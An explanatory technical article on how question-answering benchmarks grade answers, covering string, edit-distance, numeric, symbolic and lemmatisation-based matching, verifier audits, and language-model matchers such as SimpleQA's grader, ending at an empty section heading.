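ROUGE-L, a measure developed for summaries, takes word order into account. It finds the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. In its F1 form, the length of that series replaces the number of shared words in the formula. For the two sentences about Poland and Germany, the longest such series is one word, so they score 2 × 1 / (3 + 3) = 0.33. However, "4 July 1960" now gets 0.67, the same as the wrong date.

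Neither measure determines whether an answer is correct. A benchmark can average the scores, set a pass mark or, as TruthfulQA does, compare each answer with both correct and incorrect references. TruthfulQA's program accepts an answer if the closest reference is a correct one, which only works if someone has written plausible wrong answers in advance. Nayeem and Rafiei tested this method on 33 correct answers, and no wrong ones, by changing the spelling, date or time format. With ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, the average similarity to a correct reference fell from 100 to 88.9, but the program accepted 97% of the answers both before and after the change. With ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words, it rejected two answers that it had accepted before.

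### Edit distance

*HeQ* (2025), a Hebrew reading test, defines the Levenshtein edit distance as the smallest number of single-character additions, removals or replacements that turn one string into another. *Colour* is one edit from *color*, and *Nigeria* is two from *Niger*. A grader that allows a few edits therefore accepts most typing errors and spelling variants, but it also accepts different answers with similar spellings.

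An appendix to *EFFGEN* describes a rule of this kind for SimpleQA and GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks for AI assistants. If an answer fails exact match, the grader still accepts it if the edit distance is at most 2. If the reference is 1948, every year from 1900 to 1999 passes, because at most two digits differ. Similarly, *Australia* passes for *Austria*, and 12 passes for 7.

Such errors could affect many questions, since Srivastava and colleagues count 30% of SimpleQA's answers as numbers and 15% as full dates. But another appendix to the same paper says that GAIA's official program graded GAIA, and gives the two-way substring rule for SimpleQA. That rule rejects 1949 when the reference answer is 1948. The paper doesn't resolve the conflict, so it is unclear which rules produced its scores.

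Dividing by length makes the allowance stricter for short answers:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer string)

*Tiny QA Benchmark++* (2025) suggests a pass mark of around 0.75 but recommends adjusting it to human judgments. At 0.75, an answer of 1949 could pass when the reference is 1948, because their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. *EMemBench* (2026), a memory test for agents, requires an exact match for dates, times, phone numbers, filenames and similar strings, and uses edit similarity only for other text. This prevents most errors in which one character changes the meaning, but *Iran* could still pass for *Iraq* at a pass mark of 0.75, because their similarity is also 0.75.

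Edit distance is no better at recognising inflected forms, since *Krakowie* is three edits from *Kraków* and would fail where a wrong year passes.

### The 2023 regrading of NQ-open

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) measured how many correct answers exact match rejected. They drew 301 random questions from NQ-open and collected answers from 12 systems, which gave 1,490 different question-answer pairs. Two people judged every pair with the help of a search engine, without knowing which system had written the answer. They disagreed on 202 pairs, and a third person settled those.

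Exact match understated the accuracy of every system, five of which are in the table. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, answered from memory, while the other three systems first searched Wikipedia.

| System | Exact match | Human verdict | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no sample answers in the prompt (zero-shot) | 12.6% | 71.4% | 58.8 |
| InstructGPT, 64 sample answers in the prompt (few-shot) | 33.9% | 75.8% | 41.9 |
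| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% | 22.3 |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | 19.9 |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | 12.9 |

The paper describes zero-shot InstructGPT's gain as "nearly +60%". This figure is in percentage points, since the score rose 58.8 points, from 12.6% to 71.4%. The relative gain was 467%. The average gain across all 12 systems was about 24 points.

The ranking of the systems changed too. EMDR² came first under exact match, but few-shot InstructGPT came first under human grading, with a lead of eight questions. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.23 between exact match and human grading. It was slightly higher, at 0.37, between token F1 and human grading.

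Kamalloo and colleagues also categorized the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. About half (50.3%) meant the same as a reference answer but differed in form. Another 20.6% answered questions that ask for lists or have many possible answers, and 15.0% were more or less precise than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". About 14% were rejected because the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong. Only 10.1% of the 493 were longer statements that contained the reference answer word for word, so a substring rule would have accepted few of the rejected answers.

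Writing the answer key as regular expressions reduced the error but did not remove it. On CuratedTREC, an older set of questions with such a key, pattern matching understated the scores of seven systems by an average of 9.9 points.

*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reached a similar result with other models. On Natural Questions, string matching marked 61.8% of GPT-4's answers and 65.4% of Bing Chat's as correct, while people marked about 80% of each model's answers as correct.

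These models are out of date, but exact match would reject the same wordings from a current model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates the agreement between exact match and human judgment as very high for tests where the answer is copied from a given text. The NQ-open results show that agreement is lower when models write answers in their own words.

### Numerical tolerance

Numbers need a rule of their own, because rounding can change every digit of a correct answer. An absolute tolerance ε accepts an answer r for a reference a if |r − a| ≤ ε. A relative tolerance δ accepts it if |r − a| ≤ δ × |a|, so the margin grows with the reference. *ESL-Bench* (2026), a test for health agents, combines the two and uses whichever margin is larger:

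|r − a| ≤ max(0.01, 0.01 × |a|)

The fixed margin applies to references between −1 and 1, and the 1% margin applies to all others. The table compares this combined rule with three simpler ones. *EFFGEN* uses an absolute tolerance of 0.01, and *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as graders, uses a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁹.

| Answer and reference | Absolute, 0.01 | Relative, 10⁻⁹ | Relative, 10⁻⁴ | *ESL-Bench* |
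|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 for 1/3 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| 0.005 for 0.001 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| 1949 for 1948 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| 10,001 for 10,000 | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

A numeric tolerance can be too tight to accept rounded answers or loose enough to accept wrong ones. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 accepts 0.005 when the reference is 0.001, although the answer is five times the reference. *ESL-Bench*'s formula, if applied to years, would accept any year from 1929 to 1967 when the reference is 1948.

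*PhysMent* (2026), a physics benchmark, shows how a strict rule can reject essentially correct answers. Its grader requires numbers to fall within a set tolerance and otherwise searches the response for the reference text. A review of the rejected answers found 35 cases where the model had used the correct formula but rounding had pushed the result outside the tolerance. In another 15 cases, the model named the right object in a different notation, such as "2" instead of "object_2".

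No single tolerance suits every question, so it belongs in the answer key, as in SimpleQA Verified.

### Symbolic equivalence

A numerical rule can't compare (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1, because neither is a single number. A symbolic grader converts both texts into formulas, subtracts one from the other and uses algebra software to simplify the result. Here, expanding (x + 1)² reduces the difference to 0, so the two answers are equal. But the software may fail to read a formula or simplify the difference, and no algorithm can decide equality for every pair of formulas.

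The best-known tool of this kind is Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*. Its `parse` function converts text into a mathematical object, and its `verify` function compares two such objects. In an example from its documentation, the reference is the union {1,3} ∪ {2,4}, and the answer is the equal set {1,2,3,4}. The reference has to come first because `verify` does not treat the two inputs alike. In *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), Hugging Face reports using the tool to re-evaluate all 3,751 models ever submitted to its leaderboard.

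Developers also use such programs to reward correct answers while training a model, and usually call them verifiers in that context. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that rule-based verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one of these studies, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers.

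The results are worse on problems that researchers chose because the answers are hard to check. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based verifiers on 750 responses to 250 such problems. Two came with verl, a library for training models.

| Verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| verl's basic mathematics rule | 10.1% | 0.3% |
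| verl's Math-Verify module | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Math-Verify's own functions | 38.6% | 1.6% |

Using Math-Verify's functions directly instead of through verl cut the share of correct answers accepted by almost half. Math-Verify scored even lower in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), where its verdict matched the correct label in only 10 of 168 test cases (5.95%). Random verdicts would be right about half the time, so the test set probably consists largely of cases that rule-based checkers get wrong, and the figure is not a reliable guide to Math-Verify's general error rate.

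### An audit of four mathematical verifiers

The audit *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, September 2026) measured these errors without any model responses or human labels. A program takes a reference answer, such as `\frac{1}{2}` (LaTeX for ½), and rewrites it in a way that cannot change its meaning, for example by adding a full stop. The verifier then compares the two versions, and if it rejects the rewrite, that is certainly a false negative. Other changes alter the value, for example by adding 1, and if the verifier accepts one of those, that is certainly a false positive.

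Xin applied 43 kinds of change, in 14 groups, to 4,990 reference answers and obtained 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers:

- Math-Verify with its default LaTeX settings
- Math-Verify restricted to plain expressions
- a string normaliser that goes back to DeepSeek-Math and compares cleaned-up text
- a three-step cascade that first compares the text, then the numbers with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, and finally the formulas with the algebra library SymPy

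The table covers the rewrites that keep the meaning. For each verifier, Xin counted only the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, which the paper calls "in-contract".

| Verifier | In-contract rewrites | Accepted | Verdict returned | Accepted when it returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
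| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Xin says that the inputs were identical, but excluded different kinds of rewrite for different verifiers, so the number of rewrites differs. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of all 31,266 rewrites. More than a quarter of these were of kinds that the plain configuration is not meant to handle, so part of the disagreement is by design.

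**Whitespace and punctuation** caused 93.0% of the in-contract failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration and 74.1% of the plain configuration's. Both configurations accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it with a full stop or a line break at the end. Stripping such characters before the comparison is much easier than improving the software's handling of mathematics. However, the 93.0% partly reflects the design of the test, because half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of those rewrites and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but there were only 634 rewritten sets.

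A verifier can reject a correct answer, or it can return no verdict because it could not read the formula, crashed or ran out of time. The cascade accepted every rewrite it judged, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, including all the unreduced fractions and all the sets. The string normaliser judged every rewrite and wrongly rejected 4.8%. If the benchmark counts a missing verdict as wrong, the model loses the point either way, but the cascade needs to read more formats, while the normaliser needs to recognise more of them as equal.

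The distinction between rejecting an answer and failing to reach a verdict also matters for false positives. A verifier that crashes on every wrong answer never accepts one, so its false-positive rate would look perfect. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs that receive a verdict, alongside the error rates. Coverage is hard to measure with some software. According to Hugging Face's release notes, Math-Verify reports internal errors only if the `raise_on_error` option is on. If the audit left this option off, some of the Math-Verify rejections it counted may have been failures to reach a verdict.

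**Off-by-one answers.** Xin also tested whether the verifiers would accept a number that was off by 1. Three of them rejected every such answer. The cascade rejected all 1,081 where the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where it was 10,000 or more, because its relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ allows an error of 1 once the reference reaches 10,000. The cascade's overall false-positive rate of 16.0% doesn't show this threshold and would change with the size of the numbers in the test. With *SLMJury*'s tolerance of 10⁻⁹, the same error would start at a reference of about one billion.

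Xin also tested some formats outside the contract, but didn't count rejections as errors because verifiers may reasonably differ on them. Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration accepted 75.1% of answers in a `\boxed{}` command, the plain configuration 8.0% and the string normaliser none. The LaTeX configuration accepted every number in scientific notation, and the other two accepted none. Papers rarely state their verifier's settings, so Xin recommends reporting the verifier's name, version, extraction settings and the software it runs on.

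The audit does not show how much any model's score would change, because models don't produce these 43 variations equally often. For example, a verifier that mishandles a line break at the end of an answer doesn't affect the score of a model that never puts one there. The results also depend on Xin's judgment of what each verifier should handle, and they cover only openly available programs.

Xin generated 2,000 of the reference answers artificially, because sets and intervals were rare in the existing collections. Without these artificial answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%, so the gap between the best and worst verifier shrank from 41 to 31 points. Xin reports that the order stayed the same, but the paper's figures put the cascade (88.3%) just ahead of the string normaliser (87.8%).

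## Matching inflected words

The text rules described so far don't account for grammar, so they can treat two forms of one word as different answers. For example, exact match rejects *w Krakowie* ("in Kraków") when the reference answer to the question about Wawel Castle is *Kraków*. A substring search also fails, because the *ó* changes to *o* before the ending and *Krakowie* therefore doesn't contain *Kraków*.

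If the key also lists *Krakow* without the accent, a substring search matches the longer forms, but only because they happen to contain that spelling. A substring search fails for Warsaw because *Warszawa* doesn't occur in *w Warszawie*.

The table shows how seven methods treat *w Krakowie* once the program has converted everything to lower case.

| Method | What the program compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
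| Exact match | `w krakowie` with `kraków` | Rejects |
| Substring search | every part of `w krakowie` with `kraków` | Rejects |
| List of forms | each word of the reply with the five forms of the name | Accepts |
| Regex of stem and endings | each word of the reply with `krak` plus one of five endings | Accepts |
| Stemming | `krakow` with `kraków` | Rejects |
| Lemmatisation | `kraków` with `kraków` | Accepts |
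| Fuzzy matching with a pass mark of 75 | `krakowie` with `kraków`, which are 71% similar | Rejects |

### Listing the forms

The name has five forms: *Kraków*, *Krakowa*, *Krakowowi*, *Krakowem* and *Krakowie*. An author who speaks Polish can put all five in the key. The grader then has to look for them as whole words in the response, because the preposition *w* would still make exact match fail.

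Writing such lists by hand is impractical in Finnish, where a noun's form can show its number, case and owner. For example, *laitteissasi* means "in your devices" and comes from *laite*. A morphological generator can produce the forms from a dictionary and a set of rules. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2024), in *LLMs' morphological analyses of complex FST-generated Finnish words*, used the generator Omorfi to inflect about 140,000 nouns in every combination of number, case and possessive ending, which gave about 25 million forms, or roughly 180 per noun.

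The researchers wanted rare words for testing language models, not an answer key, but their check of the generator is relevant to grading. They read 200 randomly chosen forms and found 6 that were wrong, so given the sample size, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 6%. The rate could be higher for common words, because a random draw from a dictionary yields mostly rare nouns, which tend to inflect regularly.

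When a key contains a wrong form in place of the correct one, the grader can reject a correct answer. The wrong form itself does little harm, since a model is unlikely to write it. A generator may also lack the information it needs to inflect the names of new companies or little-known people, so the author may have to add these by hand.

### Patterns and stems

A regex can hold the same list in less space:

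`\bkrak(ów|owa|owowi|owem|owie)\b`

This matches exactly the five forms. The shorter pattern `\bkrak[oó]w\w*`, where `\w*` stands for any number of letters or digits, also accepts *krakowski*, the adjective, and *krakowiak*, a folk dance. With the stem shortened to `krak`, it would also accept *kraksa*, a car crash.

The pattern has to start with letters that all the forms share, which may be very few. *Łódź*, another Polish city, becomes *Łodzi* in "in Łódź", so the two forms begin with only one letter in common. Two of the Finnish forms that Moisio and colleagues discuss, *kättä* and *kädettä*, come from *käsi* ("hand") and share only *kä* with it. For such words, writing out every form is safer.

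Stemming uses general rules, usually without a dictionary, to cut off word endings in both the response and the reference. A stemmer that removes *-ie* turns *krakowie* into *krakow* but leaves *kraków* unchanged, so the two still differ. Removing accents from both would fix this, but it would also make *sąd* ("court") identical to *sad* ("orchard").

A stemmer can also mistake part of a word for an ending. In Finnish, *-si* can mean "your", as in *vetesi* ("your water"), but in *vesi* ("water") it is part of the word itself. A rule that always removed *-si* would reduce *vetesi* to *vete* and *vesi* to *ve*, so the two would not match. In English, the widely used Porter stemmer reduces both *university* and *universe* to *univers*, so a grader using it would accept one for the other.

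### Lemmatising both sides

A lemmatiser looks up a word's dictionary form or predicts it with a trained model, so it can handle changes inside the stem. PLCC and its successor PUMA both lemmatise by default. If a model replies "Zamek stoi w Krakowie, na wzgórzu" ("The castle stands in Kraków, on a hill"), their programs process the text in four steps:

1. Remove everything except letters, digits and the spaces between words: `Zamek stoi w Krakowie na wzgórzu`
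2. Convert to lower case: `zamek stoi w krakowie na wzgórzu`
3. Replace each word with its lemma: `zamek stać w kraków na wzgórze`
4. Check the conditions. A condition that requires *Kraków* finds it.

The program also has to convert the expressions in the key to their lemmas. For example, PUMA's question about a medieval fortress accepts *Krzyżacy*, a plural noun for the Teutonic Knights, which has the singular lemma *krzyżak*. Once converted, this one entry covers *Krzyżaków*, *Krzyżakom* and all the other forms.

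The key also lists *Zakon Krzyżacki* ("Teutonic Order") as an alternative, which is necessary even with lemmatisation because *Krzyżacki* is an adjective with its own lemma. Lemmatisation groups the forms of one word, but not different words with the same root, so the author still has to list those.

### Where lemmatisation goes wrong

Some inflected words have more than one possible lemma. *Polski* can be a form of the noun *Polska*, meaning "of Poland", or the adjective *polski*, meaning "Polish". If the reference is *Polska* and the lemmatiser takes *Polski* for the adjective, the grader rejects a correct answer. The capital letter would help to tell them apart, but Dadas and colleagues lowercase the text before lemmatising it. They also remove punctuation first, which may make it harder for a lemmatiser to use the surrounding words. Doing both steps after lemmatisation would preserve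 these clues.

An accepted answer in the key has no surrounding words. Even *Kraków* is ambiguous, because *-ów* is a common genitive plural ending and the word could be a form of *Krak*, the name of the city's legendary founder. If the lemmatiser reduced the accepted answer to *krak* but correctly turned *krakowie* into *kraków*, the two would not match.

Proper names can cause trouble for a lemmatiser. The name of the mountain town Zakopane looks like a form of the Polish word for "buried", so a lemmatiser may reduce *zakopane* to *zakopany* but not recognise *w Zakopanem* ("in Zakopane"), whose ending is used only for the town. Polish writes "of Kennedy" as *Kennedy'ego*, and a program that deletes the apostrophe gets *kennedyego*, which is in no dictionary. Replacing the apostrophe with a space would leave *kennedy* as a separate word.

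**Multi-word names.** The name of the Polish city Zielona Góra means "green mountain". A program that lemmatises each word separately turns it into *zielony góra*, because the lemma of a Polish adjective is its masculine form. This is ungrammatical, but correct answers still match if the answer key goes through the same program. But if the author enters *Zielona Góra* in the key as a ready-made lemma, every correct answer fails.

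Lemmatisation can also create false positives, because it removes endings that carry meaning. Polish word order is flexible, and in *Annę pokonała Maria* ("Maria beat Anna"), the ending of *Annę* marks Anna as the loser. Lemmatisation changes *Annę* to *anna*. If the reference answer to "Who won?" is *Anna*, a check for this name will then accept the sentence. Without lemmatisation, a search for the whole word *Anna* would correctly reject it.

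Authors can find many of these errors before testing any model. They can list or generate all the forms of each accepted answer, run them through the lemmatiser and check that they have the same lemma. They can then add any exceptions to the key as alternatives.

### Similar spellings in 2,700 languages

Many languages have no good lemmatiser. Chang and Bafna (2025), in *ChiKhaPo*, test whether models can translate words into and out of more than 2,700 languages, so they needed a method that works without grammatical tools. Their program accepts a translation if it fits any of five categories:

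| Category | Model's answer | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, ignoring case and punctuation | know | know |
| "Inflection", meaning a spelling similarity of at least 75 | countries | country |
| The reference occurs within the answer | El encanto | encanto |
| An "inflection" of the reference occurs within the answer | one of the quadruplets | quadruplet |
| Synonym, for answers in English only | disgusting | dirty |

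For the second and fourth categories, the program uses fuzzywuzzy, a Python package for comparing strings. Its standard ratio is

similarity = 100 × 2M / T

where M is the number of characters in the stretches that match, and T is the total number of characters in both strings. *Kraków* and *Krakowie* share *krak* and *w*, so M is 5 and T is 14, which gives 71.

| Reference and answer | M | T | Similarity | Same word? | Verdict at 75 |
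|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraków, Krakowie | 5 | 14 | 71 | Yes | Rejects |
| Łódź, Łodzi | 2 | 9 | 44 | Yes | Rejects |
| Warszawa, Warszawie | 7 | 17 | 82 | Yes | Accepts |
| country, countries | 6 | 16 | 75 | Yes | Accepts |
| Austria, Australia | 7 | 16 | 88 | No | Accepts |
| Iran, Iraq | 3 | 8 | 75 | No | Accepts |

No pass mark could classify all six pairs correctly, because Austria and Australia score higher than any of the four pairs that should match. Removing accents would raise *Krakowie* to 86 and *Łodzi* to 89, but Austria and Australia would still score 88, higher than *Krakowie*.

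The category called "inflection" therefore contains more than inflected forms. In one of Chang and Bafna's own examples, the program accepted *Egipto*, the name of the country, as an inflection of the reference Spanish translation of "Egyptian". In another, it accepted "they will have" as a synonym of "had" for a Basque verb. The benchmark deliberately ignores grammatical form because it measures whether a model knows a word's basic meaning. The wrong tense may not matter for that purpose, but a different word with a similar spelling does.

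### Hebrew prefixes

In Hebrew, short words such as "in", "to" and "the" attach to the front of the next word. *Bayit* (בית) means "house", and *babayit* (בבית), which has one more letter, means "in the house". If a question asks where someone was, both can be correct.

Token F1, which counts shared words, scores "in the house" against "house" very differently in English and Hebrew. In English, the two answers have four words between them and share one, so F1 is 2 × 1 / 4 = 1/2. Removing the article during normalisation raises it to 2/3. (*HeQ* swaps these two figures.) In Hebrew, the two answers share no whole word, so F1 is 0.

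Splitting every word into its parts would solve this, but the same string of Hebrew letters can often be split in several ways, and only the context shows which one is right. That would require a separate model, whose mistakes would affect the scores. *HeQ* therefore proposes a measure that needs no knowledge of the language, called Token-Level Normalized Levenshtein Similarity, or TLNLS. It combines token F1's comparison of words with the edit similarity from the previous section. Let G be the words of the reference, P the words of the model's answer, and s(g, p) the edit similarity of two words. Then

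TLNLS(P, G) = (sum over all g in G of the highest s(g, p) for any p in P) / max(|P|, |G|)

For each word in the reference, the program finds the most similar word in the answer. It then adds up these similarities and divides by the number of words in the longer text. The two Hebrew answers are one edit apart and the longer one has four letters, so they score 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

To validate the measure, the researchers first compared different correct answers that people had recorded for the same question. They then compared 100 wrong answers from a trained model with the correct ones. A good measure should give high values in the first row and low values in the second.

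| Average similarity | Token F1 | Edit similarity of the whole answer | TLNLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between correct answers to the same question | 0.576 | 0.389 | 0.727 |
| Between wrong and correct answers | 0.019 | 0.233 | 0.093 |

TLNLS is clearly better at recognising that two correct answers agree. The second row is weaker evidence, because the researchers picked answers with an F1 below 0.1 and then confirmed by hand that they were wrong, so F1 was bound to do well on them. The selection also left out wrong answers that share a word with the reference, such as "King Solomon" for "King David", which are the hardest to tell from correct ones.

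TLNLS can score a correct answer lower than F1 does. "David" and "King David" get an F1 of 0.67 but a TLNLS of 0.5. TLNLS also suits Polish less well than Hebrew, because most Polish prepositions are separate words. *Krakowie* alone scores 0.625 against *Kraków*, but the extra word in *w Krakowie* halves the score to 0.31. The wrong answer *Australia* scores 0.78 against *Austria*, which is higher than the score for the correct Hebrew answer.

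The years 1948 and 1921 share two digits, so TLNLS would give a wrong year half marks. To prevent this, the program uses ordinary F1, which is 0 for these two years, whenever digits make up more than half of either answer. This rule can miss dates with a written month. "September 4, 1961" has more letters than digits, so it gets a TLNLS of 0.92 when the reference is "September 4, 1960".

Five systems tested on *HeQ* scored between 6 and 9 points higher under TLNLS than under F1, but their ranking stayed the same. The best system, the multilingual model mBERT, scored 71.4 under F1 and 78.2 under TLNLS.

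### When the form is the answer

When a question asks for a particular form, lemmatisation would hide the mistakes that the test should find. If the question is "What is the locative of *Kraków*?", the only correct answer is *Krakowie*, but a grader that lemmatises would also accept *Krakowa*, *Krakowem* and *Kraków* itself.

PLCC converts the text to lower case even with lemmatisation switched off, so a question about capital letters needs a regex condition. *PUMA* lets annotators switch off all normalisation for a rule. Even then, a condition that only requires *Krakowie* accepts a response that lists all five forms, so the question should ask for a single word and the key should exclude the other forms.

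Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025), in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, test inflection directly. They asked models to inflect 200 adjective-noun pairs, such as *kollane päevalill* ("yellow sunflower"), in seven combinations of case and number, which made 1,400 questions. The genitive singular of the example is *kollase päevalille*. A morphological synthesiser (also called a generator) produced the reference answers. Scores ranged from 5.6% for a small Qwen3 model to 95.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the grader had lemmatised the answers, a model could have scored close to 100% by copying the pair from the question.

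The key for such a test must still include all equally correct forms. Estonian has two ways to say "into the house", *majja* and *majasse*, and if the key had only one, answers using the other would be marked wrong.

The same benchmark has models correct the grammar of whole sentences, and scores each correction as 1 / (1 + edit distance). A perfect correction gets 1, and one wrong letter reduces the score to 0.5, however long the sentence is. If the original sentence has only one wrong letter, a model that returns it unchanged therefore gets 0.5.

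*MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) sets out more detailed rules for Modern Greek. Its 500 items test forms of nouns, adjectives and verbs, and half of them require a full set, such as all six persons of a verb in one tense. The answer key lists every accepted variant. The genitive of *παύση* ("cessation"), for example, can be the everyday *παύσης* or the more formal *παύσεως*. The article is optional, because the question already specifies the case and number. The accent has to be exact, because a grader that removed accents would confuse *νόμος* ("law") with *νομός* ("prefecture").

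The researchers posed every item in two ways. In one, the program checked which of four forms the model assigned the highest probability. In the other, the model had to write the answer, and an item counted only if every form was correct. The table shows six of the eight models.

| Model | Chooses the right form | Writes every form correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Sophea-Genesis-1 | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81.8% | 63.0% |
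| Gemma-4-31B | 64.0% | 52.6% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 83.6% | 36.0% |
| Llama-Krikri-8B | 81.6% | 30.2% |
| Meltemi-7B | 76.8% | 13.6% |

EuroLLM-22B ranks second in this table at choosing an answer but is far behind Qwen3.6-27B at writing one. Sophea-Genesis-1 is the researchers' own model, and part of its training targeted inflection, although they kept the benchmark's words out of that part.

Perros and colleagues suggest that Krikri and Meltemi, which were built for Greek, may rely on memorised forms. Formatting could also explain part of their results. The models had to write one form per line, in order, without grammatical labels or pronouns, so a model that ignored these instructions could lose points for correct forms. In a separate instruction-following test, Meltemi met all of a prompt's requirements only 35% of the time, while every other model did so at least 71% of the time.

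### Checks against human judgement

Of these graders, Chang and Bafna's was checked most directly. For each combination of model and translation direction, they picked a random language and judged at least ten responses by hand.

| Task | Responses checked | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating single words | 283 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Translating a word in a sentence | 121 | 10.7% | 1.7% |
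| Translating whole sentences, graded word by word | 229 | 5.7% | 1.7% |

They consider these rates low and the grader reliable. But the percentages appear to be shares of all the responses checked, most of which were wrong. In the second task, 10.7% of the 121 responses is 13 false positives. The models' average score on that task was under 12%, which would mean about 14 accepted responses in a sample of this size. Unless the sampled languages were much easier than average, most of the accepted answers may have been wrong.

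The evidence for the Polish graders is more limited. Dadas and colleagues report no comparison with human verdicts for PLCC. The audit of PUMA found few wrongly rejected answers, so the lemmatiser can't have caused many false negatives there. But the audit did not cover accepted responses, where cases like *Annę pokonała Maria* would appear.

In the Greek and Estonian tests, the main risk is a mistake in the answer key. A single linguist verified all the Greek items, so there is no measure of agreement between experts. Perros and colleagues argue that this matters less than usual because grammar determines the correct form, though a second linguist might still notice a missing variant. Lillepalu and Alumäe compared their Estonian benchmark with human judgement by asking people which of two models gave the better answer to open-ended questions. These judgements correlated strongly with results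 on some of the benchmark's tasks, which suggests that those tasks rank models sensibly but doesn't show whether the program graded individual word forms correctly.

None of these checks isolates the effect of lemmatisation. A benchmark's developers could measure it by grading the same saved responses with and without the lemmatiser, then having people judge every response whose verdict changes, much as Si and colleagues did for longer alias lists. This would show how many correct and how many wrong answers the grader accepts only because of the lemmatiser.

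## Using a language model to compare answers

A language model can often recognize that "the capital of Poland's Lesser Poland province" means Kraków, while a rule can match the two only if someone has added that phrase to the key. Many benchmarks therefore use a second model, called a matcher, which takes the question, the reference answer and the response and decides whether the response agrees with the reference.

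### What the matcher receives

A program inserts the three texts into a fixed prompt that lists the possible verdicts, then reads the verdict from the matcher's output. Chandak and colleagues, for example, told their matchers to end with a 0 or 1 between two tags so that a simple pattern could find the verdict. They ran the matchers at temperature 0 to reduce variation between runs.

Their prompt tells the matcher to check only whether the response agrees with the reference, not whether it is correct. A prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* also forbids using outside knowledge.

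Most of the prompt used by Chandak and colleagues' matcher deals with responses that only partly agree with the reference. The matcher accepts a response that is more specific than the reference, such as "Labrador" for "dog", but rejects one that leaves out part of the reference. A response may also add other correct answers, but the prompt does not cover added answers that are wrong, as in "Kraków or Warsaw". Numbers must have a relative error below 1%, which is as unsuitable for years as *ESL-Bench*'s margin. A good model may treat years differently anyway, but the prompt has no instruction to do so.

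### SimpleQA's grader

Wei and colleagues wrote a more detailed prompt for SimpleQA, and several later benchmarks have adapted it. A ChatGPT model uses the prompt to grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even tentatively, and not attempted if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it.

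The table shows some of the examples from the prompt, slightly shortened. The question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, and the reference answer is *Malia and Sasha*.

| Response | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | Correct | Doubt does no harm if the full answer is there |
| Malia, Sasha and Susan | Incorrect | One name is wrong |
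| Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie | Incorrect | One of the alternatives is wrong |
| Malia | Incorrect | The model presents half the answer as all of it |
| One of them is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | Not attempted | The model admits what is missing |

The prompt also tells the grading model to accept misspelt personal names if they clearly refer to the same person, and to accept responses that omit details the question makes obvious, such as "California" after "San Francisco". One example, meant to show that a response can omit the unit, counts 1.75 as correct for a height of 1.73 m, which breaks the prompt's rule about the last significant figure.

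Wei and colleagues did not study the grader formally, but they read 300 graded responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, the grader rejected 15 correct answers, about 1.6% of the correct ones.

The grader was less reliable at separating "incorrect" from "not attempted" in a Korean version of the test. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, found that it chose "not attempted" too often, for instance when a model falsely claimed that no clear records existed. After they added counter-examples to the prompt, the grader's agreement with experts on this distinction rose from 75.27% to 97.58%, though they measured this on only one model's responses.

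Moving a response from "not attempted" to "incorrect" lowers SimpleQA's F1 but does not change the percentage of correct answers. With c correct, i incorrect and n unattempted answers, F1 = 2c / (2c + 2i + n). A model with 30 correct, 50 incorrect and 20 unattempted answers has an F1 of 33.3%. If 10 of the 20 unattempted answers should have counted as incorrect, F1 falls to 31.6%. Epoch AI avoids most of this problem when it runs SimpleQA Verified, because it tells models that guessing carries no penalty and reports only the percentage correct.

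*The FACTS Leaderboard* adds a fourth grade, "unknown", for when the grader is unsure whether the response and the reference agree. It also samples three grades per response from Gemini 2.5 Pro and averages them. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't remove mistakes the grader makes every time.

### Grading without a reference answer

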